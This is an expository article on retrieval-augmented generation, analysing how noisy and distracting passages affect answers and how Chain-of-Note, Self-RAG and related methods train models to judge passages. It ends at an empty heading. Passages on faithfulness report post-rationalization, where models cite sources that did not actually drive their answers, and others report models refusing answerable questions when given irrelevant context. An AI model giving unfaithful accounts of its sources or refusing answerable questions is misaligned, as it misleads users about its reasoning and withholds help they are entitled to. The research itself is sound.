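# Training language models to write judgments of retrieved passages: reading notes, reflection tokens and rationales

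## Retrieved passages, noise and the judgments models are trained to write

Retrieval-augmented generation is a method for answering questions with a language model and a search component. The search component fetches a handful of passages, from sources such as Wikipedia or a company's internal files, and the model receives them along with the question. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to 2020, when researchers at Facebook formally introduced it and Google published a closely related method called REALM. Without retrieval, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is the information stored in its weights during training. That knowledge becomes outdated and is limited on obscure subjects.

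The usual notation calls the question *x*, the passages *d*₁ to *d*ₖ and the answer *y*. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, write the ideal system as

p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(y | dᵢ, x) · p(dᵢ | x)

so that each passage influences the answer in proportion to how well it fits the question. Real systems take a shortcut. They put the *k* top-ranked passages into the input all at once, next to the question, and the model has to do the weighing itself.

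Suppose someone asks when the Forth Road Bridge in Scotland opened, and the search component returns three passages:

- Passage 1 is about the Forth Road Bridge, a suspension bridge for road traffic, and gives 1964 as the year it opened.
- Passage 2 is about the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge over the same estuary, which opened in 1890.
- Passage 3 is about how cheesemakers age cheddar.

The right answer is 1964. The answer to worry about is 1890.

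### Kinds of noise and what they cost

A noisy passage is one that does not help answer the question. Passage 3 is noisy because it is off-topic. Passage 2 is a distractor because it gives an opening date for a different bridge with a nearly matching name. A passage that dated the road bridge itself to 1974 would be false. Its wording would not reveal the error, so the model could catch it only by comparing the passage with another one or with its own parametric knowledge.

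Even off-topic passages can lower a model's accuracy. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, passages retrieved for other questions, and its accuracy dropped by more than 10 points on average over five question sets. In a sample of errors they examined, the model's wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. Random passages therefore often led the model to wrong answers it had not copied from them. Other work has found that distractors are harmful but random passages are not. The findings may differ because of the model used and whether a useful passage was included with the random one.

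For distractors there is a proper measure. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, show a model the question and a single irrelevant passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage or else output NO-RESPONSE. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is then

DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model assigns NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.1 when shown only passage 2, the passage's distracting effect is 0.9. A passage counts as a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. The cheddar passage would presumably score close to zero.

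Amiraz and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when a distractor is placed beside a passage that contains the answer. They tested seven open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. Even Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2% when a hard distractor accompanied the right passage.

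The measure can count other behavior as distraction. A model that does not follow the instruction to abstain appears distracted by every passage, which is roughly what happened with the small Falcon-3-3B, and a model that gives the right answer from memory is also scored as distracted. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question. The accuracy losses come from a separate test and do not have this problem.

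Better search will not solve the problem. In the same experiments, the irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were the most distracting, and adding a reranker (a second model that re-sorts the search results) made the top few more distracting still. An irrelevant passage that two systems have ranked highly is likely to mislead the model too. Noise also affects newer models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports performance drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models across tasks that include retrieval, reasoning and tool use. It also reports that more computation at answer time made results worse in noisy settings. Writing out a judgment is extra computation at answer time, so we can't assume that it helps.

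### What the judgments look like

One family of remedies trains the model to assess the passages in writing. "Written judgment" will do as a common name for whatever the model writes about them. On the bridge question, the three best-known forms would come out roughly like this:

- Chain-of-Note produces a reading note on each passage before the answer. For passage 1: "This gives the opening of the Forth Road Bridge as 1964, which answers the question." For passage 2: "This concerns the railway bridge, which opened in 1890, and does not answer the question." For passage 3: "This is about cheese and is irrelevant."
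- Self-RAG, the method of Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, adds reflection tokens to the model's vocabulary, special items with a fixed set of values. Passage 1 would get "relevant", and the answer 1964 drawn from it would get "fully supported" and perhaps 5 out of 5 for usefulness. Passages 2 and 3 would get "irrelevant".
- InstructRAG, from Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, has the model write a rationale covering all the passages together: "Passage 1 is useful because it dates the Forth Road Bridge to 1964. Passage 2 describes the neighbouring railway bridge and passage 3 is unrelated. The answer is 1964."

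Of these, the token takes the least compute to generate and is the least informative. It marks passage 2 as irrelevant but doesn't show that the problem is a mix-up of two bridges.

### Training without any judgment

The obvious alternative to having the model write judgments is answer-only training, in which it sees questions with good and bad passages and the target text is just the right answer.

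Yoran and colleagues developed RetRobust in 2023 to train a model to answer better with relevant passages and no worse with irrelevant ones. Each training example included, with equal probability, the top search result, a low-ranked result (around ninth place on average) or the top result for a different question. A thousand questions were enough to train the model to do this. For multi-hop questions, which require the model to chain several facts together, the target output also contained sub-questions and their answers, but no judgment of whether a passage was useful.

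This training protected Llama-2-13B against bad passages and seems not to have hurt its performance otherwise. When tested with random passages, the model scored within one standard deviation of a version trained and tested without passages. Yoran and colleagues also trained a version on top search results only. The version trained on mixed passages beat it by just 0.2 points when the test passage was the top result, and by 3.2 points when it was random.

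The noise in RetRobust was fairly mild, and the same training method gains more from harder noise. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with five passages each, choosing the most distracting passages they could find or generate and including no useful passage in half the cases. They again trained the model to give only the answer. On test questions from Natural Questions where none of the passages contained the answer, the untrained model got 12.8% right. Training on ordinary reranked search results raised this to 19.9%, and training on hard distractors raised it to 32.0%. But where a useful passage was present, the model trained on hard distractors scored 59.8%, against 63.2% for the one trained on ordinary results. Anyone comparing a judgment-writing model with an answer-only model should therefore check what noise the answer-only model was trained on, because easy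 training passages make it a weaker baseline.

A more recent approach uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a question and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes one such method, Knowledgeable-R1. It runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question several times from memory, without passages, and several times with passages.
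2. The training program takes the answers from memory and computes how probable the model would find them with the passages in its input.
3. It scores every answer for correctness, pools the two sets, and makes answers that score above the pool's average more likely in the presence of the passages.
4. It shrinks the penalty on answers from memory that score below the average, by a factor that can go as low as 0.01. Passages are right more often than not, and without this step the model would unlearn the habit of falling back on memory.

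If the passages falsely date the road bridge to 1974 and the model would answer "1964" without them, training raises the probability of "1964" even when the false date is in the prompt.

On multi-hop questions paired with deliberately false passages, Qwen2.5-7B (an open model from Alibaba) scored 25.93% without the passages and 13.47% with them. Fine-tuning on answers raised its score with the passages to 24.92%, standard reinforcement learning to 26.94%, and Knowledgeable-R1 to 43.94%. With correct passages, Knowledgeable-R1 did slightly worse than standard reinforcement learning, 75.08% against 77.56%. The Knowledgeable-R1 model scored only 36.70% on the false-passage questions when it saw no passages, so ignoring the false passages can't explain its higher score with them. Perhaps they still contained some true intermediate facts, or perhaps the model learned something about how the test's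 designers falsify text. Accuracy also depended heavily on the mix of training data. With 1% false passages in training instead of 50%, accuracy on false passages was 17.34%, only three points above standard reinforcement learning.

Knowledgeable-R1 prompts the model to reason freely before it answers, and the model may well discuss the passages there, so this is not a pure case of answering without writing. But the model isn't trained to judge passages, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

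### How researchers keep score

Four measures come up again and again.

Exact match counts an output as correct only if the entire output, after routine normalization, equals an accepted answer. If the accepted answer is "1964", then "It opened in 1964" is marked wrong. When a model also writes notes, the scorer must therefore extract the final answer before comparing it.

Substring accuracy is less strict and counts an output as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. Wei and colleagues use it for most of their tests, as do Amiraz and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues use it for GPT-4. Its drawback is that an output can pass with the wrong final answer. In the bridge example, an output that mentions 1964 while discussing passage 1 but then gives 1890 as its answer still counts as correct.

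Rejection rate is the share of questions on which the model declines to answer, typically by writing "unknown". It is informative only on questions the model has no way of answering, and only alongside an accuracy figure, because a model that always declines scores 100%.

Noise ratio is a property of the test: the share of retrieved passages that are noisy. With *k* passages and a noise ratio of *r*, Yu and colleagues include *k·r* noisy passages and *k·(1 − r)* relevant ones, so a ratio of 20% with five passages means one noisy passage. The bridge example has a ratio of two thirds. The ratio gives the railway bridge and cheddar passages equal weight, but work on the distracting effect shows that they aren't equally bad, so two tests with the same ratio can differ a lot in difficulty.

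### Two questions about written judgments

Papers that propose written judgments generally report gains over their baselines. Do the judgments cause those gains, and can a reader tell from them which evidence the model actually used?

Any gain from training a model to write judgments can be split into two parts by cause. The answer-time effect depends on the model writing the judgment before it answers. For example, a model that has written that passage 2 concerns the railway bridge is less likely to then answer 1890. The training-time effect remains when a model trained on judgments answers without writing them. This distinction matters in practice because Yu and colleagues measured about 12 seconds per question with notes and 0.6 seconds without. If most of the gain is a training-time effect, a model can be trained on notes and then answer without them.

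Yu and colleagues argue that the model filters out irrelevant content by writing notes before it commits to an answer. Yoran and colleagues credit training on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. Yu and colleagues also provide evidence for a training effect, because a version of their model that spent half its training on notes and then answered without them was only slightly less robust. A third possibility is that scoring inflates the gains, since longer outputs have more chances to contain the string that substring accuracy looks for. This follows from the metric's definition. Wei and colleagues come closest to raising it when they acknowledge the limits of pattern-matching and add a language model as judge, but their stated concern is that pattern-matching misses correct answers in different words, which would lower scores.

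The question about evidence depends on two properties that are easy to confuse, accuracy and faithfulness. An accurate judgment is right about the passage, as a careful human reader would assess it. A faithful judgment correctly reports which passages influenced the model's own answer. For example, a model may have learned in training that the road bridge opened in 1964. It writes "Passage 1 gives 1964, which answers the question" and then answers 1964. The note is accurate, but if the model would have given the same answer with passage 1 deleted, the note is not faithful, because it presents the passage as the source of the answer. A note can also be faithful but inaccurate, as when a model wrongly calls passage 2 relevant and answers 1890 because of it.

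Readers who use the notes only to find the useful passage need them to be accurate, while those who want to learn why the model answered as it did need them to be faithful. Evidence on faithfulness from citations, which are similar to written judgments, is discouraging. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. They call this fault post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers from prior belief and attaches a source that happens to fit. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that the earlier method lacked and got a much lower figure, about one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it started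 from, and one was slightly worse.

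## Chain-of-Note: a written note on each passage before the answer

Yu and colleagues, most of them at Tencent AI Lab, designed Chain-of-Note in 2023 to give a model noise robustness and "unknown robustness". Their definition of noise robustness includes falling back on parametric knowledge when the passages are useless. Unknown robustness means answering "unknown" when neither the passages nor the model's parametric knowledge contains the answer.

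Chain-of-Note attributes four faults to models that answer directly from passages. These models may respond to the surface of a text rather than its meaning. They have trouble when passages contradict each other. They rely too heavily on the passages and neglect what they learned in training. And a bare answer gives the user little idea of how the model reached it. Writing notes first is meant to help with all four, but the notes can explain an answer only if they accurately reflect how the model reached it.

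### From passages to notes to an answer

An ordinary retrieval-augmented model maps the question and passages to an answer, {x, d₁, …, dₖ} → y. Chain-of-Note keeps the same input and lengthens the output:

{x, d₁, …, dₖ} → {n₁, …, nₖ, y}

Here nᵢ is the reading note on passage dᵢ. A language model generates text from left to right, so the probability of the whole output splits into a factor for each note and one for the answer. Writing *d* for all the passages together:

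p(n₁, …, nₖ, y | x, d) = [Πᵢ p(nᵢ | x, d, n₁, …, nᵢ₋₁)] · p(y | x, d, n₁, …, nₖ)

In the last factor, the answer depends on both the notes and *d*, because the passages stay in the input. The notes can influence the answer, but the model can also ignore them. It could correctly note that passage 2 is about the railway bridge and still copy 1890 from that passage.

Yu and colleagues built the format around three types of note:

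- The passage answers the question, and the model takes its answer from there. Passage 1 in the bridge example is of this kind.
- The passage doesn't answer the question but gives context from which the model can infer the answer. Suppose passage 1 said only that the road bridge opened 53 years to the day before the official opening of the Queensferry Crossing, the newer road bridge beside it. The note would record this. The model would then have to remember that the Queensferry Crossing opened in 2017, and subtract.
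- The passages are irrelevant and the model doesn't know the answer either, so it writes "unknown". This could happen if the search returned only the railway bridge and cheddar passages.

The prompt covers the remaining case, where the passages are irrelevant but the model knows the answer. Its five steps are to read the question and five passages, write notes on their key points, discuss their relevance, answer from the relevant passages if there are any, and otherwise answer directly without considering the passages. So a model that remembers when the road bridge opened should dismiss passages 2 and 3 in its notes and answer 1964. The instructions don't include the word "unknown", so a model would have to learn from examples to refuse.

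### The training examples

Having people write notes on thousands of passages would be expensive, so Yu and colleagues had a larger model do it. According to the later version of their paper, they sampled 10,000 questions from the Natural Questions training set, prompted GPT-4 with instructions and examples of the three note types, and had people check a small part of the output before GPT-4 wrote the rest. The first version lists ChatGPT as the writer instead. The trained model's results on the three main question sets are identical to the second decimal in both versions.

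Whichever model produced the examples had probably learned many more facts than Llama-2 7B, the small model that Yu and colleagues then trained on them. This complicates the third note type, because whether "unknown" is the right response depends on what the answering model has learned, and the examples presumably reflect what the larger model had learned. Some of them may have trained Llama-2 to answer from memory when it had never learned the answer.

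Training was standard fine-tuning, with three passes over the data, but the length of the notes caused a problem. Notes on five passages might run to a couple of hundred tokens and the answer to three or four, so if every token counts equally, nearly all of the training signal comes from the notes. Yu and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that equal weighting could make the final answers worse and slow training. They therefore computed the loss on the notes and answer together half the time, and on the answer alone the other half.

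Chain-of-Note compares its note-writing model with another copy of Llama-2 7B, trained on the same questions and passages to give only the answer. This is the right kind of baseline, but the two models also had different prompts. The answer-only model was just instructed to answer the question briefly, while the note-writing model was also instructed to disregard irrelevant passages. Any advantage the note-writing model shows on noisy input could therefore come partly from that instruction as well as from the notes.

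### Results on ordinary search results

Yu and colleagues tested the models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA (questions from trivia and quiz-league websites) and WebQ (questions collected through Google's search suggestions). DPR, a search component, retrieved the passages from Wikipedia.

With ordinary search results, the notes helped a little. Exact match rose from 47.39 to 48.92 on Natural Questions, from 74.92 to 76.27 on TriviaQA and from 29.58 to 32.33 on WebQ. The paper reports averages of 48.49 without notes and 50.46 with them, a gain of 1.97, but the scores beside them average 50.63 and 52.51, a gain of 1.88. The discrepancy hardly affects the gain, but the averages need to be recomputed before they are compared with another paper's.

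Yu and colleagues also tried Chain-of-Note on GPT-4, changing only the prompt. They scored these outputs by substring accuracy, so the numbers aren't comparable with those for Llama-2.

| GPT-4 prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 54.0 | 74.2 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| Passages, direct answer | 61.8 | 70.6 | 56.8 | 63.1 |
| Passages, chain-of-thought | 63.6 | 71.2 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
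| Passages, notes | 63.8 | 74.6 | 58.8 | 65.7 |

Chain-of-thought is the important comparison because it also has the model write before answering, but only tells it to think step by step, without asking it to assess the passages. Writing notes scores 1.3 points higher on average, but only 0.2 higher on Natural Questions and 0.4 higher on WebQ. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which is what a sample of 500 questions per set would produce. If the samples were that size, the gap on Natural Questions is a single question.

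Almost all of the advantage comes from TriviaQA, where it is 3.4 points. TriviaQA is also the only set on which retrieval hurt GPT-4, lowering its score from 74.2 to 70.6. Notes raised the score to 74.6, about the same as with no passages. So the notes seem to have helped GPT-4 mostly by undoing harm from retrieval on questions it could already answer. The notes prompt told it to answer without the passages when none was relevant, and the chain-of-thought prompt did not. The longer outputs may also have raised substring accuracy.

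### Results by noise ratio

The main evidence for Chain-of-Note comes from a test in which Yu and colleagues controlled the amount of noise in the model's input. They kept only the questions for which the search had found relevant passages, 2,086 of 3,610 on Natural Questions. They then worked down the ranked search results, taking relevant and irrelevant passages in fixed proportions. The search had therefore ranked the irrelevant passages highly, and many were presumably distractors. The scores below are exact match for Llama-2 7B, averaged over the three question sets.

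| Noise ratio | Answer-only training | Chain-of-Note | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.93 | 67.65 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 62.96 | 65.74 | 2.78 |
| 40% | 61.19 | 63.26 | 2.07 |
| 60% | 58.96 | 61.16 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 54.52 | 57.70 | 3.18 |
| 100% | 39.72 | 47.66 | 7.94 |

Yu and colleagues report the last row in their abstract, as an improvement of 7.9 points with entirely noisy passages. But notes also add 2.72 points in the first row, where every passage is relevant, so only about 5.2 points of the gain (7.94 − 2.72) are specific to noise. The drop from no noise to all noise gives the same figure, since it is 25.2 points with answer-only training and 20.0 with notes.

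The remaining 2.7 points need another explanation, and one of the paper's examples suggests one. Both models had to say which language the first winner of the Jnanpith Award, an Indian literary prize, wrote in. One passage names the winner, G. Sankara Kurup, and another lists him as a Malayalam author. The answer-only model gave his name, while the note-writing model took a fact from each passage and answered "Malayalam". Both passages were useful, so the notes helped the model combine information and stay focused on the question. Training on longer text from a stronger model could also have improved Llama-2's answers in ways that have little to do with judging passages.

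The middle rows support the filtering argument less than the bottom row does. At a noise ratio of 80%, the gain is 3.18 points, only 0.46 more than with no noise, even though sorting good passages from bad should help most when just one in five is relevant. From no noise to 80% noise, the answer-only model loses 10.4 points and the note-writing model loses 10.0. Nearly all of the noise-specific benefit appears in the last step, when no relevant passages remain.

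At that point there is no good passage, so the best a model can do is ignore them all and answer from memory. The breakdown by question set suggests that this is what the notes helped with. The noise-specific gain is 8.82 points on TriviaQA, against 3.50 on Natural Questions and 3.35 on WebQ. TriviaQA is also where Llama-2 could answer the most questions from memory. A version trained without passages got 67.76% of those questions right, compared with 42.89% on Natural Questions and 40.29% on WebQ.

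The version without retrieval averaged 50.31 on the questions in the noise test. With only noisy passages, the answer-only model scored 10.6 points lower, and notes recovered about three quarters of that loss. Yu and colleagues describe the result as nearly as good as having no retrieval. That is fair, particularly on Natural Questions, where the shortfall was about one point, compared with about 3.5 on the other two sets.

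A user would also gain less than 7.9 points from notes when a real search fails. On the full Natural Questions test, notes added 2.3 points when the search had found no relevant passage and 1.2 when it had found one. When Yu and colleagues removed the relevant passages, notes added 7.55 points on the same question set. The gain was probably larger because they could only remove relevant passages where the search had found some, and those questions were easier to answer from memory. Without passages, the model answered 42.89% of them correctly, compared with 28.80% of the full set. When a real search fails, the subject is often obscure and the model's memory is less likely to help.

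The search found a relevant passage for about 74% of the Natural Questions test questions. When the two gains are weighted by these proportions, about three fifths of the overall improvement on that test came from questions where the search found a relevant passage.

Yu and colleagues also ran the noise test with random Wikipedia passages. Both models did better with these than with irrelevant passages from the search results, which fits later work on distractors. The note-writing model did better than the answer-only model with both kinds of passage.

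### Refusals: judgment or caution

Yu and colleagues tested unknown robustness on RealTimeQA, a set of questions about current events. They used questions from after May 2023, which Llama-2 hadn't seen in training, and supplied only noisy passages. The model could still get a few right because some answers hadn't changed since the training data was collected. The last column below divides exact match by the share of questions the model didn't reject.

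| Passages | Model | Exact match | Rejection rate | Exact match on questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant search results | Answer-only | 15.62 | 6.07 | 16.6 |
| Irrelevant search results | Chain-of-Note | 15.72 | 12.95 | 18.1 |
| Random | Answer-only | 14.52 | 7.16 | 15.6 |
| Random | Chain-of-Note | 15.53 | 17.65 | 18.9 |

The 10.5-point rise in the rejection rate reported in the abstract is for random passages. With irrelevant search results, a more realistic test, the rise is 6.9 points. The later version of the paper still gives 10.5 in its text, but its table includes only the search-result rows, so it doesn't support that figure.

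With both search results and random passages, the note-writing model refused at least about twice as often and got slightly more questions right. The share of questions with a wrong answer fell from 78% to 71% with search results and to 67% with random passages. That is a benefit if wrong answers are harmful, but the model still answered at least two thirds of the questions wrong.

It is less clear whether the extra refusals reflect better judgment. A model can refuse more often because it recognizes which questions it can't answer, or because it has become more reluctant in general. These are hard to tell apart on RealTimeQA, where over 80% of the answers are wrong, so even a random refusal usually replaces a wrong answer. With random passages, the answer-only model would have lost only about 1.6 points of exact match if it had refused an extra 10.5% of the questions at random. The note-writing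 model gained a point instead, which suggests better judgment. But notes also raised exact match where there was no noise, so better answers to some questions could have offset the loss from indiscriminate refusals on others.

A fairer test would compare models that answer the same share of questions, known as coverage, so that no model scores higher simply by answering fewer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) does this by reporting accuracy on the answered questions at each level of coverage. The Chain-of-Note results give only one point for each model, at different coverage, so they don't allow this comparison.

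Irrelevant passages may make a model generally reluctant to answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models given only irrelevant passages tend to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. It also found that better refusal behavior doesn't necessarily bring higher accuracy or better calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). In an extreme case from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from its context received three true but off-topic passages and abstained in all 147 runs. Without passages, which required a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly.

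Chain-of-Note didn't have this effect on Llama-2. With entirely noisy passages, the note-writing model answered more questions correctly than the answer-only model on all three main question sets, and greater reluctance to answer would not by itself produce that gain. It still answered fewer correctly than the model without passages. The published scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so some of this shortfall could be over-refusal. The evidence suggests that writing notes improved the model's judgment somewhat, with an unknown amount of added caution.

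Asking for notes doesn't seem to be enough to produce refusals. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that untuned models prompted in the Chain-of-Note style refused none of 128 unanswerable examples.

### The cost of writing notes

Writing notes increases the time per question from 0.61 to 12.02 seconds on eight A100 graphics processors, because the model generates the notes one token at a time, including notes on passages it then dismisses. With ordinary search results, the notes improved exact match by less than two points.

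Yu and colleagues say that the extra computation needed to write notes is a major limitation, and that it varies because complicated passages can lead to longer notes. Their hybrid training version avoids this computation by answering without notes.

Later methods also use notes, but in different ways. *EviNote-RAG* (2025) trains a model to write concise notes on the evidence that supports an answer. *Augmenting LLM Reasoning with Dynamic Notes Writing for Complex MultiHop QA* (2026) uses notes in place of longer retrieved text in systems that search several times before answering, so the system can take in more material overall. The model has to write the notes, but they can reduce how much it has to read. The paper reports an average improvement of 15.6 points across three such systems.

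## Self-RAG: relevance and support tokens that select the answer

In Self-RAG, the model drafts a separate continuation from each passage and grades each draft with reflection tokens. The program that runs the model then keeps the drafts with the best grades. Chain-of-Note has no such step outside the model to make the answer follow the notes.

Noise robustness was only part of Self-RAG's aim. Asai and colleagues, at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM, objected that ordinary systems fetch a fixed number of passages even for requests that need none, such as writing a poem, and that the usual training does not make a model stick to what its passages contain. Self-RAG therefore trains the model to decide whether to search and to check each sentence, as well as to judge whether passages are relevant.

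### The four groups of tokens

Self-RAG writes its response in segments. In the experiments a segment is one sentence.

| Token group | Input | Values | What it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Question, plus any text written so far | yes, no, continue | Whether to search before the next segment |
| IsRel | Question and one passage | relevant, irrelevant | Whether the passage has useful information for the question |
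| IsSup | Question, passage and segment | fully supported, partially supported, no support | How much of the segment the passage backs up |
| IsUse | Question and response | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | How helpful the response is |

"Continue" means that the last passage still has material for the next sentence. "No support" also covers sentences that contradict the passage.

Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 produce the first labels, and their instructions defined each judgment. One worked example for relevance asks how old a candidate for the US House of Representatives must be and supplies a passage on the Senate. The correct label is "irrelevant", so the definition of that label covers distractors like the railway bridge. For support, GPT-4 had to check the sentence against the passage without using outside knowledge. For usefulness, it was to disregard both the passage and whether the response was true.

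Under these definitions, accurate tokens do not protect against a false passage. Suppose a passage wrongly says that the Forth Road Bridge opened in 1974. For a question about when the bridge opened, the passage is on topic, and the sentence "It opened in 1974" follows from it, so the correct labels are "relevant" and "fully supported".

### Training, step by step

1. Asai and colleagues sampled examples from existing training sets and had GPT-4 label them, with a separate prompt for each token group. They kept about 12,600 labels for Retrieve, 19,300 for relevance, 11,200 for support and 3,800 for usefulness.
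2. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on these labels. The result is the critic, a model whose only job is to predict reflection tokens.
3. They ran the critic over 145,619 pairs of a prompt and a good response, and inserted its tokens into the responses along with retrieved passages. About 63% of the pairs came from general instruction-following data. The rest came from sets that call for factual knowledge, including Natural Questions.
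4. They trained the final model, called the generator, on the expanded text. They built it from Llama-2 in two sizes, 7B and 13B.

The last step uses ordinary next-token prediction. With *r* for the reflection tokens, the generator learns to maximize

log p(y, r | x)

averaged over the training set. The passages stay in the text but don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers and tokens without learning to write passages. At answer time the critic is no longer needed, because the generator writes its own tokens. Asai and colleagues compare the critic to the reward model in reinforcement learning. A reward model has to run throughout training, whereas the critic does its work once, beforehand.

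In the third step, the correct response influences which passages the generator trains on. When the critic judges that a search would help, the query contains both the prompt and the entire correct response. For each sentence of the response that needs evidence, the critic then grades every retrieved passage for relevance and for support of that sentence. If any passages are relevant and support the sentence at least partially, the program adds one of them to the training text, with preference for the highest-ranked. If none qualifies, it adds one of the retrieved passages at random.

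For the bridge question, the search query would contain "1964". That should rank the road bridge passage higher and the railway passage lower, and the critic would then favor a passage that supports 1964. A real user's query doesn't contain the answer, so the generator probably receives more distractors in use than in training. Amiraz and colleagues found that training on hard distractors helped a great deal when no passage contained the answer, but Self-RAG's procedure tends to keep such distractors out of the training data.

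Some of Self-RAG's training text contains useless passages. In one published example, the prompt is about delegating tasks and the inserted passage is about software design workshops. The passage is labeled "irrelevant", and the original sentence follows unchanged. The generator is thus trained to some extent to write good text after a bad passage, much as in RetRobust. It seems to use this ability rarely on factual questions, where only 2% of its correct answers were absent from the passages.

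### How the tokens choose an answer

At the start of each segment, the generator assigns probabilities to the Retrieve tokens. The program searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

The default threshold δ is 0.2, so a search runs even when the model assigns "no" three times the probability of "yes". Raising δ makes searches rarer. Asai and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy more on PopQA, which asks questions about obscure subjects, than on PubHealth, which has health claims to label true or false.

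After a search, the program gives the generator each passage separately, five of them by default. From each one the generator writes a relevance token, the next segment, and then tokens for support and usefulness. The program scores the segment *y*ₜ written from passage *d* as

f(yₜ, d) = p(yₜ | x, d, y₍<ₜ₎) + 1.0 · s(IsRel) + 1.0 · s(IsSup) + 0.5 · s(IsUse)

The first term is the probability the model gave to the segment's text. The other three are token scores multiplied by their default weights. If *q* is a token's probability divided by the total for its group, the scores are:

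- s(IsRel) = q(relevant)
- s(IsSup) = q(fully supported) + 0.5 · q(partially supported)
- s(IsUse) = q(5) + 0.5 · q(4) − 0.5 · q(2) − q(1)

For longer responses, the program runs a beam search over sentences. It keeps the two best partial responses after each segment, extends both, and returns the best complete one. For short questions, Asai and colleagues provide a script that retrieves passages only once and picks among the single-passage answers. Their code has separate switches for the support, usefulness and text-probability terms, and anyone who runs Self-RAG as a baseline and leaves them off is testing a different selection rule.

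The table below works through the bridge question with two passages. The probabilities are invented.

| | Passage 1 (road bridge): "It opened in 1964" | Passage 2 (railway bridge): "It opened in 1890" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| q(relevant) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| q(fully), q(partially), q(no support) | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| s(IsSup) | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| q(5), q(4), q(3) | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
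| 0.5 · s(IsUse) | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Total score | 3.015 | 2.075 |

The program returns 1964. Text probability alone would have returned 1890, so the tokens changed the answer. The change came entirely from relevance and support, because the usefulness scores are equal. Both sentences look like complete answers, and usefulness doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Taken literally, the first term also shrinks as a sentence gets longer, so the tokens would have even more influence in long responses.

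Self-RAG can still select a wrong answer if the tokens are wrong. Suppose the model had missed the difference between the bridges and given passage 2 a relevance of 0.90 and the same support score as passage 1. The wrong answer, 1890, would then have a total of 3.065 and be selected. Asai and colleagues published a real error of this kind. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris. It labelled the passage relevant, answered "Sam Harris" and labelled the answer fully supported. Their annotation marks both tokens as wrong because the passage is about a different book with a similar title.

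The program can also apply the tokens as a hard filter and discard any segment with an undesirable label. In the table, the most likely support token for passage 2 is "fully supported", so a filter on "no support" would keep 1890, while a filter on "irrelevant" would remove it. In another published output, the 13B model was given a passage saying that Rory Tapner stepped down as head of the bank Coutts in 2015. It wrote that he had held the post since 2010, as if he still did, and then labelled its own sentence contradictory. Weighted scoring left the sentence in the output, but a hard filter on that label would have removed it.

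The generator processes one passage at a time, so it never sees two conflicting passages together while it writes a segment. If one passage dates the road bridge to 1964 and another to 1974, both candidates can get the highest relevance and support ratings. The choice then depends largely on the probability of the text, and the model's memory may or may not favor the true date. Combining facts is also harder than in Chain-of-Note. The question about the first Jnanpith Award winner needed a name from one passage and a language from another. Self-RAG could only combine them by giving the name in one sentence and the language in a later one, which the script for short questions does not allow.

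### Influence on the answer without an account of how it was written

A reading note can affect the answer only if the model reads it back as it writes the answer. Self-RAG's program uses the relevance and support tokens to rank candidate answers, so part of Self-RAG's effect occurs at answer time by design.

Asai and colleagues showed this influence by changing only the weights in the formula and keeping the model the same. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers with citations, a higher weight on support made citations more precise. It also lowered the fluency score, because longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the passages don't fully support.

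The tokens don't always affect the answer. If all five passages lead the generator to write 1964, the tokens determine only which passage is cited. When the program doesn't search, there are no passages to rank. A token can also change the answer for the worse, as in the second version of the bridge example.

Influencing the choice of answer is also different from being faithful to how the model produced it. The label "fully supported" describes how a sentence relates to a passage. If a sentence gives the date 1964 and passage 1 supports it, the label would be the same whether the model had read the date there or remembered it from training.

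The generator writes the support and usefulness tokens after the segment, so they can't have affected its wording. The relevance token comes before the segment and could affect its wording, but only as a reading note could, by being in the text that the model continues from. The ranking formula doesn't show whether it does.

So a log of the scores would correctly explain why the program chose one candidate over another, but not why the model wrote either of them. The log would also need to include the probabilities, because a reader who sees only the word "relevant" can't tell whether the model gave it a probability of 0.55 or 0.95, and the program treats those very differently.

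### How accurate the tokens are

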